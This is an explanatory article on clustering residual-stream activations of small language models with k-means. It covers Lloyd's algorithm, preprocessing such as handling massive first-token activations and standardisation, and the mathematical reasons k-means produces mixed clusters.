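# Clustering the Residual-Stream Activations of Small Language Models with K-Means, and the Problem of Mixed Clusters

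## What does it mean to cluster a language model's activations?

Clustering a language model's activations is a way to survey what the model represents. A researcher runs text through the model, saves the vector of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text at one chosen depth, and groups the vectors that lie close together, usually with a general-purpose algorithm called k-means. The researcher then reads the text behind each group and tries to name the group. Some groups are easy to name because they contain only years, for example, or only closing brackets. Others contain text with no evident connection, and these mixed groups are the main difficulty with the method.

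### From text to vectors

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) introduced the GPT-2 models, which have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They use byte pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens and splits infrequent ones into smaller pieces.

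GPT-2, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers. Pythia-70M has 6 layers and uses 512 numbers per token. It is one of a family of models released for research in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), along with their training data and many versions saved during training.

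The layers do not replace a token's vector. Each one reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ its value for one token is

$$x_\ell = e + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell ,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding and $u_j$ is whatever layer $j$ added. An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. (Many authors also use the word for the output of a single neuron.) An article of 1,000 tokens therefore yields 1,000 activations at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, each of them a point in a space of 512 dimensions. The same word in two different sentences gives two different points, because the attention parts have added information from the surrounding text.

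The individual coordinates of the residual stream mean little. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Rotation also preserves the distance between any two points, so a method that uses only distances gives the same groups before and after the rotation.

### The k-means objective and Lloyd's algorithm

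K-means takes $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a number of clusters K, which the researcher must choose beforehand. It looks for the division into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_K$ with the smallest inertia:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \sum_{x_i \in C_k} \lVert x_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 , \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{x_i \in C_k} x_i .$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the centroid of cluster $k$, the mean of its members. For Pythia-70M, each squared distance is a sum of 512 squared differences. The formula does not use the meaning of the text. If the clusters have nameable content, it is because the model placed activations with similar content near each other.

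Finding the division with the lowest possible inertia is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large collections. Researchers settle for an approximation, typically by Lloyd's algorithm, and Silva-Sánchez and Lederman (2025), in *An Observation on Lloyd's k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, follow the common habit of calling that procedure simply "the k-means algorithm". It begins with K provisional centroids, often K of the activations picked at random, and alternates between two steps:

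1. Assign every activation to its nearest centroid.
2. Move every centroid to the mean of the activations now assigned to it.

It stops when a round changes no assignment.

Five points in the plane can illustrate this, with K set to 2 and the starting centroids at points A and C.

| Point | Squared distance to (1, 1) | Squared distance to (4, 2) | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0 | 10 | 1 |
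| B (1, 3) | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| C (4, 2) | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| D (10, 1) | 81 | 37 | 2 |
| E (10, 3) | 85 | 37 | 2 |

The squared distances from the points to their nearest centroids add up to an inertia of 78. Each centroid then moves to the mean of its points, (1, 2) for A and B and (8, 2) for C, D and E, which lowers the inertia to 28 and completes the first pass. In the second pass, C is at squared distance 9 from the first centroid and 16 from the second, so it moves to the first cluster. The centroids move to (2, 2) and (10, 2), and the inertia falls to 10. The third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops with A, B and C in one cluster and D and E in the other.

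We can judge an inertia of 10 by comparing it with the five points' total squared distance from their common mean, which is 86.8. Replacing each point with its centroid leaves about 12% of the variance unaccounted for, and the other 88% is called the explained variance. The same measure applies to any method that replaces each activation with a simpler approximation.

Neither step can raise the inertia. Assigning each point to its nearest centroid minimises the inertia for fixed centroids, and moving each centroid to the mean of its points minimises it for fixed assignments. A finite set of points can be divided in only finitely many ways, so the algorithm must stop, but it may stop at a division with much higher inertia than the best one. For example, if the points are the corners of a wide rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 2), (10, 0) and (10, 2), and the two centroids start at (5, 0) and (5, 2),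 the algorithm puts the bottom corners in one cluster and the top corners in the other, then stops with an inertia of 100. Splitting the points into left and right pairs would give an inertia of 4. Researchers therefore often run the algorithm from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest inertia.

K-means divides the whole space into clusters, including the parts with no data. In the five-point example, the border between the clusters is the vertical line halfway between the final centroids, at a horizontal coordinate of 6. A new point at (5, 40) would join the left-hand cluster even though it is far from every point in it. With more centroids, the space is divided into many cells with flat boundaries, and each cell contains the locations closer to its own centroid than to any other. K-means assigns every activation to exactly one cell, using an arbitrary rule to break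 ties. It has no category for activations that fit no cluster well, and it can't record that an activation belongs partly to two clusters. Each activation's 512 numbers are reduced to a single label between 1 and K.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Most current work on the internals of language models starts from features rather than clusters. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "a quotation is open". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the more strongly the feature is present, the further the activation extends along that direction.

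Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores features as directions, and stores more of them than it has dimensions. The directions must then overlap, but this works because only a few features are present at any one token. If the hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few of these directions.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this sum. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, express the aim as

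$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset, the $d_i$ are the learned directions, and the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for all but a few directions. An activation can thus carry several labels at once, which makes the sparse autoencoder the chief rival to k-means for this purpose.

### Earlier clusterings

Researchers were clustering the internal vectors of neural networks before the transformer existed. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a small network on strings from an artificial grammar. They used a type of network introduced by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which takes one item at a time and receives its own previous hidden vector as a second input. Cluster analysis showed that the hidden vectors encoded information about the path taken so far through the grammar,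 to the extent that this helped predict the next symbol.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Elman (1990), *Finding Structure in Time*. Elman generated 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word. The input code gave every word its own bit, so all pairs of words were equally different. After training, Elman saved the hidden vector for each of the more than 27,000 words in the stream, averaged the vectors for each word, and applied hierarchical clustering, which builds a tree where similar items join low down and whole groups join higher up. The tree separated verbs from nouns. It grouped verbs by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. It divided nouns into animate and inanimate, and separated humans from animals. Food and breakable things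 also formed their own groups. When Elman replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", without further training, "zog" took the position in the tree that "man" had held.

A colleague, Tony Plate, warned that the averaging could produce such a pattern by itself. Words of one category follow similar words, so their average vectors would resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all the individual vectors as well and obtained the same tree, with no occurrence of any word on another word's branch. This removed the averaging but did not compare the trained network with an untrained one. Elman also knew which categories the tree should contain because he had written the sentence generator, whereas nobody has such a list for ordinary text.

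Thirty years later, in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, Thompson and Mimno (2020) applied k-means to transformers, including GPT-2, to find the topics of a text collection. They took vectors from the last three layers, averaged the vectors of words that the tokenizer had split into pieces, dropped very common and very rare words, and clustered the rest with K at 50, 100 and 500. They used spherical k-means, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. In GPT-2's next-to-last layer, with K at 500, "metal" appeared in one cluster with sodium, potassium and lithium and in another with punk, folk and jazz. Clustering dictionary words, with one vector per word, could not have separated these two senses. GPT-2's final layer gave poor, repetitive clusters, which they attributed to its vectors all pointing in nearly the same direction.

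*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) brought clustering into the study of how models work internally. A network built from simple on-off units divides its activation space into a vast number of regions, or polytopes, and acts as one fixed linear map within each. Neighbouring regions apply similar maps, so the rest of the network treats activations that are close enough together in nearly the same way. The researchers argued that such activations therefore probably have similar meanings. To check this, they clustered activations from GPT-2 small on a random sample of the Pile, a large public text collection. Most clusters appeared to have a single meaning. Some in the later layers grouped DNA strings or particular emotional states, while one at the first layer grouped the word "is" and its contracted form.

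That experiment differs from a k-means map of the residual stream in two ways. The vectors came from inside the MLPs, where a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The algorithm was HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can leave isolated points out of every cluster. Black and colleagues consider the choice of algorithm unimportant, provided that it groups activations that are sufficiently near each other. K-means does not guarantee this, because it sets no limit on the width of a cell and assigns even isolated points to a cluster. People named the clusters by reading examples, which is not always conclusive. For example, when the team clustered the neurons' on-off patterns in a related experiment, they labelled one group as words followed by commas, "or conjunctive pronouns?"

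### Mixed clusters

A cluster is mixed if members sampled from the whole of it share no single describable content. In an invented example, a researcher clusters a million activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M with K at 500 and draws twenty members at random from cluster 137. Nine are commas in lists of chemical names, six are the word "her" in romantic fiction, and five are opening brackets in Python code. No single description covers all three types without also covering most of the collection. If the researcher labels the members by these types, the purity of the sample, which is the share with the most common label, is nine in twenty, or 45%.

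A cluster can be broad without being mixed, as long as one description fits all its members. Commas from chemistry, fiction and legal opinions can all be described as commas, and assorted nouns as nouns. Bricken and colleagues describe the corresponding problem in a one-layer model, where a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The mixing in cluster 137 could also be hard to see. The twenty members nearest the centroid might all be commas between chemical names, and a researcher who read only those would record the cluster as clean.

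## How is a cluster map of a small model made, and which preparation steps change it?

A cluster map of Pythia-70M takes little time or memory to compute. Most of the choices that shape it come before k-means starts: which text, layer, and token positions to use, and whether and how to rescale the activations.

### The procedure and its costs

The researcher first picks a text collection, and the map can show only distinctions that occur in that text. Black and colleagues found clusters of DNA strings in GPT-2 small using text from the Pile, but a map built on encyclopaedia articles would probably have none. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the activations of ten language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut each passage off at 128 tokens.

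Some researchers also filter by word. Thompson and Mimno, who were looking for topics, removed every word that occurred in more than a quarter of the documents or in fewer than five. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, kept only the 1,000 most frequent tokens. A map meant to survey the whole model should keep every token. It will contain many clusters of commas, articles and prepositions, because these make up much of any text.

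The researcher then runs the model over the text and saves one vector per token at the chosen layer, skipping padding (filler tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length). The researcher must also record each vector's document and position to find the text again later, since k-means returns only cluster numbers.

One million activations from Pythia-70M, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 1,000,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 2 GB. Each pass of Lloyd's algorithm compares every activation with every centroid, and each comparison takes 512 multiply-adds, so a pass with K at 4,096 takes about 2 trillion. A processor that performs 100 billion per second would finish a pass in about 21 seconds and fifty passes in under twenty minutes. Keeping all the distances in memory would take another 16 GB, so programs usually process the activations in batches. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so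 the same number of activations would need 4.5 times as much storage and arithmetic.

Mini-batch k-means suits larger collections because it updates the centroids from a small random sample at each step. Voita and colleagues used it to sort 5 million activations into 10,000 clusters. At 512 dimensions, a full pass over that collection would have taken about 26 trillion multiply-adds.

Once the centroids have settled, the researcher assigns every activation to its nearest centroid and reads the members of each cluster. With a million activations and K at 4,096, a cluster has about 244 members on average. The researcher should see the text before each token and the token that follows it, because some clusters make sense only when the next token is visible.

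### Dropping the first position

Researchers often leave out the first token of each text, or the start marker that some tokenizers add there. In these models, attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the first token has no context to represent. Its activation can also be enormous, which affects k-means more than the missing context does.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that in many models a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. They call each of these coordinates, rather than the whole vector, a "massive activation". A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Massive activations appear in a few fixed dimensions. In GPT-2 they appear only at the starting token, while in LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, they also appear at the first full stop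 or line break. Their values hardly depend on the text. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B ruined its predictions, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

The first token can attend only to itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards a direction that triggers the large values. In LLaMA2-7B, this happened with 99.65% of the tokens in the vocabulary when they came first in the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to a single channel in the input of one MLP. Later tokens then direct much of their attention to the first one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes this as working like a bias, a constant that does not depend on the input. The large values therefore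 matter to how the model works, but they carry little information about the text.

Suppose one activation in a hundred lies 50 times as far from the mean as the others. Each outlier's squared distance is 2,500 times that of an ordinary activation, so the outliers supply 2,500 / (2,500 + 99), or 96%, of the total variance. K-means++, a popular way to choose starting centroids, picks each new one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first pick is an ordinary activation, the second will be an outlier more than nine times in ten.

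One centroid may not be enough for the first-token activations either. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 small, first-position activations have an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) But two vectors of length 50 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 have a squared distance of 50, compared with 2 for two vectors of length 1 at right angles. K-means could therefore lower the inertia by splitting the first tokens further while leaving much of the ordinary text together.

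The measured values are about as extreme as the invented ones. Delisle and Tan computed the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most. At a middle layer, it was 82% in Pythia-70M, 97% in GPT-2 small and 78% in Gemma-2-2B. They then recomputed the share for several models on a smaller sample, leaving out some tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
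|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position is enough for GPT-2 small. Gemma-2-2B also requires dropping the start marker wherever it occurs. In the two Pythia models, most of the problem remains, so other positions must also hold very large values. Full stops and line breaks are plausible candidates. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that such tokens can attend mostly to themselves, which makes them similar to a first token. Pythia-70M is not in the table, and it may behave like the larger Pythia models rather than like GPT-2 small.

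A researcher mapping a Pythia model can discard unusually long activations. When Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, they tried discarding activations more than ten times the median distance from the mean. On GPT-2 small, the autoencoder trained this way reconstructed ordinary tokens slightly better than the standard one did, but it did very badly on the discarded tokens. A k-means map made this way would also fit the discarded tokens poorly, so it is safer to leave them unlabelled.

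Text length also affects the map, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. For Pythia-160M, the first component accounted for 88% of the variance when Delisle and Tan used chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with chunks of 512, and 33% with chunks of 2,049. Two researchers who otherwise follow the same steps on the same model could therefore get different maps if they use different chunk lengths.

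These outliers also inflate the explained variance. The sparse autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Pythia-70M left 2.0% of the total variance unexplained, but 11.3% of the variance outside the first component. For GPT-2 small, the figures were 0.4% and 14.1%. A k-means map with a few centroids on the outliers could also explain most of the variance while describing ordinary text poorly, so the explained variance should be computed after the outliers are removed.

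### Dimensions with very large values

Even without outlying tokens, some dimensions can vary much more than others. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 30 and the other 511 each have a standard deviation of 1. The first dimension has a variance of 900 and the others have a combined variance of 511, so the first dimension accounts for 900 / 1,411, or 64%, of the total.

K-means will mostly group activations by their value in the high-variance dimension. If those values follow a normal distribution, splitting the data in half along that dimension lowers the inertia by about 41%, compared with about 0.05% for the same split along any other dimension. Reducing the variance within each slice to 1, the level of the other dimensions, would take around fifty slices. Activations in the same slice have similar values in that one dimension but may have nothing else in common.

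Timkey and van Schijndel found this kind of imbalance in GPT-2 small and three other models. It usually comes from one to five coordinates, which they call "rogue dimensions". When they removed the three dimensions with the most variance at the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, the distances between activations in the remaining 765 dimensions accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in the original distances. Their sample included first tokens, which probably caused much of this, given the figures in the table above. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to position and to full stops. At the final layer, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity barely changed GPT-2's predictions, so a dimension can dominate the distances without affecting the output much.

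The usual remedy is standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In the example, this cuts the large dimension's share of the variance from 64% to 0.2%. Timkey and van Schijndel tested several remedies by comparing the cosine similarity of word pairs with human similarity ratings, and found standardisation the most reliable. Subtracting only the mean helped in most cases but not at GPT-2's final layer, where one to three dimensions still drove the differences. Also removing the top seven principal components did not fix the problem there. They did not test clustering, but k-means depends on the same distances.

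Standardisation gives a dimension that hardly varies, perhaps because it holds only noise, as much weight as any other. It also makes the map depend on the coordinate axes, so rotating the space would change the clusters, whereas rotation does not affect ordinary k-means. Whitening avoids that dependence by rescaling along the principal components, though it magnifies the weakest directions even more. When Delisle and Tan whitened GPT-2 small's activations before training a sparse autoencoder, the unexplained variance outside the first component fell only from 13.7% to 13.4%.

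A milder option is to subtract only the first principal component, which Delisle and Tan found very effective at making the most important features of their sparse autoencoders reproducible. This is a separate step from using principal components to reduce the number of dimensions. In GPT-2 small, subtracting the first component seems to remove little useful information. That component predicted none of the variation in token frequency, while the rest of the activation predicted 94% of it. Replacing the component with its average for each token position raised prediction loss only from 3.929 to 3.933. In Pythia-160M, the same replacement raised the loss from 3.975 to 4.054, so the component probably carries some information besides position in that model.

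### Centring and spherical k-means

Centring does not affect ordinary k-means, because it moves every activation by the same amount and so leaves the distances between them unchanged. It matters for methods that compare angles, because residual-stream activations share a large common offset from the origin. Timkey and van Schijndel found that two randomly chosen tokens in GPT-2 small have an average cosine similarity of 0.485 at layer 6 and 0.885 at layer 12.

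Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared offset of length 10 and an individual part of length 3 at right angles to it. Two activations whose individual parts point in opposite directions still have a cosine similarity of (100 − 9) / 109, or 0.83. If the individual parts are at right angles, the similarity is 0.92. After centring, these similarities are −1 and 0.

The researcher should drop outliers before computing the mean. If one activation in a hundred lies 50 units away, and these outliers all point in roughly the same direction, they move the mean by half a unit, which is a large error when the typical activation has length 1.

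Many methods also divide each centred activation by its length. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prepared activations from Gemma-2-2B this way before grouping them:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\lVert a - \mu \rVert} ,$$

where $a$ is an activation and $\mu$ is an estimate of the common offset. If features are directions, Rumbelow reasons, then the angle between two activations should determine how far apart they are.

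Spherical k-means applies that reasoning to clustering. It assigns each activation to the centroid with the highest cosine similarity and rescales every centroid to length 1. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ordinary k-means on normalised activations gives nearly the same result. The methods differ slightly because ordinary k-means does not rescale its centroids, and a centroid is shorter when its members point in more varied directions.

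Without normalisation, ordinary and spherical k-means can group the same points differently. Take the points (3, 0), (30, 0) and (0, 3). The first is at squared distance 729 from the second and 18 from the third, so ordinary k-means with K set to 2 groups the first with the third. Spherical k-means groups the first with the second because they point in the same direction. If each direction is a feature, the first two points have the same feature at different strengths, and the spherical grouping is easier to name.

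Normalisation discards the strength of an activation, so a faint trace of French and a page of fluent French could end up in the same cluster with nothing to tell them apart. The direction of an activation very close to the mean may be mostly noise, yet after normalisation it counts as much as any other. There is some evidence that length carries little information. In GPT-2 small, Delisle and Tan found that length predicted none of the variation in token frequency and only 5% of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token. But this is a weak test, because a few huge first-token activations account for most of the differences in length. Rumbelow left the comparison with other distance measures to future work. In the meantime, a researcher can use spherical k-means and store each activation's length next to its cluster number.

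Normalising limits the damage from outlying tokens, because no activation can be longer than 1, but it does not replace scaling the dimensions. In the earlier example, the dimension with a standard deviation of 30 would still determine most of each activation's direction.

### Choosing the layer

The choice of layer affects what information the clusters carry. Voita and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next token in news text, with activations of 512 numbers, the same width as Pythia-70M. They clustered the activations at each layer and measured the mutual information between cluster and token, which is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token. From the bottom layer to the top, the clusters held progressively less information about the current token and more about the next one. This makes sense, since the model predicts the next token from its top layer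 and can discard details of the current one that do not help. Voita and colleagues cautioned that mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and they also looked for the same trend with other methods.

In a small model, a map of a low layer should consist mostly of clusters for particular tokens, like the first-layer cluster for "is" that Black and colleagues found. In a layer near the top, a cluster may contain different tokens that all precede the same kind of word. Someone who reads only the tokens and the text before them could mistake such a cluster for a mixed one.

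It is harder to say at which layers activations group by topic. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compared 688 short texts that expressed the same content in different forms, such as symbols and prose. In GPT-2 small, the texts grouped by topic at all four layers tested, all in the upper half of the model, but in Gemma 2 9B they did so only at the final layer. This evidence is indirect because the comparison used sparse autoencoder features for whole texts rather than the activations of single tokens.

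Preparation can also create differences between layers. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component held 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 21% after the second layer and 93% after the fourth. It still held 78% after the tenth, but only 6% after the normalisation that follows the last layer. In untrained copies of the model, it held between about 4% and 5% throughout. Maps made from unscaled activations would therefore differ between layers partly because this component distorts them by different amounts. This may explain the poor topics that Thompson and Mimno got from GPT-2's final layer, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that, after standardisation, the last layers matched human similarity ratings about as well as the middle ones. A fair comparison requires recomputing the mean, the outlier cutoff and any scaling for each layer.

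A token's position in the text can also affect the clusters at any layer. Delisle and Tan's linear regression on GPT-2 small's middle-layer activations predicted 99% of the variation in token position, and 83% without the first component. Some clusters might therefore group tokens by position rather than meaning. Counting the positions of each cluster's members will show whether they do.

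## Why does k-means put unrelated content into one cluster?

Mixed clusters can occur even after careful preparation and when the data contain clear groups, because the division with the lowest inertia can itself put unrelated activations together. In such cases, a longer search or better starting centroids won't help.

### Large groups get most of the centroids

Imagine that activations had only one dimension. One frequent kind of content supplies 10,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 4. Two rare and unrelated kinds supply 100 points each, in tight groups at 20 and 30. With K set to 3, splitting the frequent kind into two clusters and putting both rare kinds in the third gives lower inertia than giving each kind its own cluster, as a person would.

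| Division into three clusters | Large group | Small groups | Total inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per group | 13,333 | 0 | 13,333 |
| Large group halved, small groups merged | 3,333 | 5,000 | 8,333 |

Points spread evenly over a width of 4 have a variance of 4²/12, or 1.33, which gives the large group an inertia of 13,333. Splitting the group in half reduces this to 3,333, a drop of 10,000. The two halves take two of the three centroids, which leaves one for both small groups. That centroid is at 25, where there are no data. Each of the 200 points in the small groups is 5 away from it, which adds 200 × 5² = 5,000 to the inertia. The drop is twice the increase, so the solution with the lowest inertia merges the two unrelated groups.

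More generally, halving a group of $n$ evenly spaced points over a width $w$ saves $nw^2/16$, and merging two tight groups of $m$ points at a distance $d$ costs $md^2/2$. Provided that both small groups are far from the large one, merging them pays whenever

$$d < w \sqrt{\frac{n}{8m}} .$$

In the example the limit is 14.1. With 10 points in each small group it would be 44.7, about eleven times the width of the large group. A fourth centroid would solve the problem here, because separating the small groups reduces the sum of squared distances by 5,000, while cutting the large group into thirds instead of halves reduces it by only 1,852. But a real text collection contains a great many rare topics, and a limited number of centroids has to cover both them and the frequent tokens.

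Suppose a sample contains 50,000 commas and two rare topics with 100 activations each. If the commas follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, splitting them into two equal clusters reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres by about 0.64 per comma, or 31,800 in total. Merging the two topics increases it by $50d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between their centres. Splitting the commas and merging the topics therefore gives a lower total unless $d$ is more than about 25, which is 25 times the commas' standard deviation in any one direction.

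*Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020) gives the standard result for where the best centroids lie when K is very large:

$$\lambda(x) \propto f(x)^{d/(d+2)} ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the density of the data around $x$, $\lambda(x)$ is the density of centroids there, and $d$ is now the number of dimensions. In one dimension the exponent is 1/3, so a region with 100 times the density of data has only 4.6 times the density of centroids. With 10 dimensions it has 46 times the density, and with 512 it has 98 times. In high dimension, then, centroids are distributed almost in proportion to the data, and clusters have similar numbers of members.

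With a million activations and K at 500, the average cluster has 2,000 members. At that rate, a topic with 100 activations would get a twentieth of a centroid. This estimate assumes a smooth density and a very large K, so it is only a rough guide to real clustering. A rare topic can still get its own centroid if it is far enough from everything else.

*Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) describes the "uniform effect" as the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size even when the true groups differ greatly in size. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits the observation to Xiong and colleagues in 2006 and explains that the centres of small groups gradually move into the region of the large one.

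Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this failure on artificial two-dimensional data in *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails*. They generated three round groups of equal radius that contained 69%, 29% and 2% of the points. K-means with K set to 3 split the largest group, assigned much of it to the smallest group's cluster, and produced three clusters of nearly equal size. The result scored 0.48 for normalised mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings match exactly and 0 when they are independent. Raykov and colleagues attribute the failure to slight overlap between the groups. Overlap may make the failure worse, but k-means also fails on the one-dimensional example, where the groups don't overlap.

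One way to reduce mixing is to set K higher than the number of groups. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) recommends starting with a large K, which gives purer clusters, and then merging similar ones. On a language model's activations, this would split each frequent token across many clusters.

*Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, a study of layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, found separate clusters for the preposition "in" after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. The clustering procedure was partly responsible for this splitting. It ran k-means with K at 64, then repeatedly split every cluster in two until there were 2,048. Each of the original 64 clusters therefore ended up with 32 parts, regardless of its size.

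### Wide and elongated groups

The boundary between two k-means clusters lies halfway between their centroids, however wide the groups on either side are. Suppose 1,000 points lie evenly between 0 and 20 and another 1,000 form a tight group at 24. If the centroids start at the true means, 10 and 24, the boundary falls at 17, and the 150 points between 17 and 20 are assigned to the tight group's cluster. Both centroids then move left, and so does the boundary.

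The boundary stops moving at about 15.2. The right-hand cluster then contains the whole tight group and 242 points from the edge of the wide one, and the inertia has fallen from 33,333 to about 23,000. If the tight group were closing brackets and the wide one were assorted nouns, about a fifth of the bracket cluster would be nouns. Those nouns would be far from the average noun but not necessarily related to brackets.

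K-means can do worse on elongated groups. For example, suppose two parallel strips lie 4 apart, each with 1,000 points spaced evenly over a length of 20. Giving each strip its own cluster produces an inertia of 66,667. Cutting across both strips at the middle produces only 24,667, but each cluster then contains half of each strip, so its purity is only 50%. For strips of length $L$, giving each strip its own cluster produces the lower inertia only if they are more than $L/2$ apart.

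A strip in activation space could be a kind of content that varies strongly in one respect. For instance, dates and prices might each form a strip if their activations varied with the size of the number. K-means could then produce one cluster of dates and prices with small numbers and another of those with large numbers. A reader might be able to name these clusters, but if the activations varied with something less obvious, such as position in the text, both clusters would look mixed.

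Raykov and colleagues also tested k-means on groups with other shapes, again with three groups in two dimensions and K at 3.

| Groups | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|
| Round, equal numbers, different radii | 0.57 |
| Round, equal numbers and radii, plus four outliers | 0.67 |
| Elliptical, equal volumes, one rotated | 0.56 |
| Elliptical, different shapes and sizes, overlapping | 0.56 |
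| Elliptical, different shapes and sizes, far apart | 1.00 |

The rotated ellipses barely overlapped, and a person could easily separate them by eye. K-means failed to separate them in 100 random restarts. When Raykov and colleagues started it from the correct assignment, it moved to a worse one with lower inertia. The last row is the exception because the groups are far enough apart that their shapes no longer matter.

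If every group were stretched in the same way, a single rescaling of the whole space could make them all round, but Raykov and colleagues note that finding it is probably at least as hard as finding the clusters. If the groups are stretched in different directions, no single rescaling can make them all round, so the standardisation and whitening described earlier can solve only part of the problem.

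Real activations seem to form uneven groups. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of many flexible regions to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow and centred on a single token, such as "in" or "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as films or emotions. Activations within a region varied along interpretable directions, which differed between regions. In a region for films, for example, some directions separated genres.

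This is moderate evidence that k-means makes the wrong assumption about shape. The fitted model gave every region ten directions of variation by design, so it was very unlikely to show that the regions were round. But the design did not require some regions to be narrow and others broad, and they differed in this way, as in the example with the brackets and nouns.

### Only the strongest features determine the cluster

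Under the superposition hypothesis, activations are sums of features, so an activation may not have the single true group we have assumed so far. For example, an activation for the French word "rouge" contains features for a colour, a language and a grammatical role, but k-means gives it only one label.

Suppose for simplicity that the feature directions are at right angles. (Under superposition this is only roughly true.) The squared distance between two activations is then the sum of the squared differences in feature strength:

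$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \sum_i \bigl( f_i(x) - f_i(y) \bigr)^2 .$$

A feature with strength 5 therefore affects the distance 25 times as much as one with strength 1. Rumbelow uses colour words as an example to explain the consequence. To add invented numbers to this example, suppose each activation contains one of 10 colours with strength 5, one of 5 languages with strength 2, and one of 4 grammatical roles with strength 1, with all combinations equally common.

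| K | Grouping | Inertia per activation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything together | 26.45 | 0% |
| 5 | By language | 23.25 | 12% |
| 5 | By colour, with some colours merged | 16.45 | 38% |
| 10 | By colour | 3.95 | 85% |
| 50 | By colour and language | 0.75 | 97% |
| 200 | By colour, language and role | 0 | 100% |

With K at 10, k-means separates the colours. With K at 50 it divides each colour by language, and with K at 200 it divides each of those clusters by role. It never produces a cluster for French. Even when K is 5, the number of languages, merging colours gives lower inertia than grouping by language.

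K-means would need one cluster for each combination of options, or 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 clusters, whereas a method that could give each activation several labels would need only 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 labels. Adding a choice of 10 topics would raise these totals to 2,000 clusters and 29 labels.

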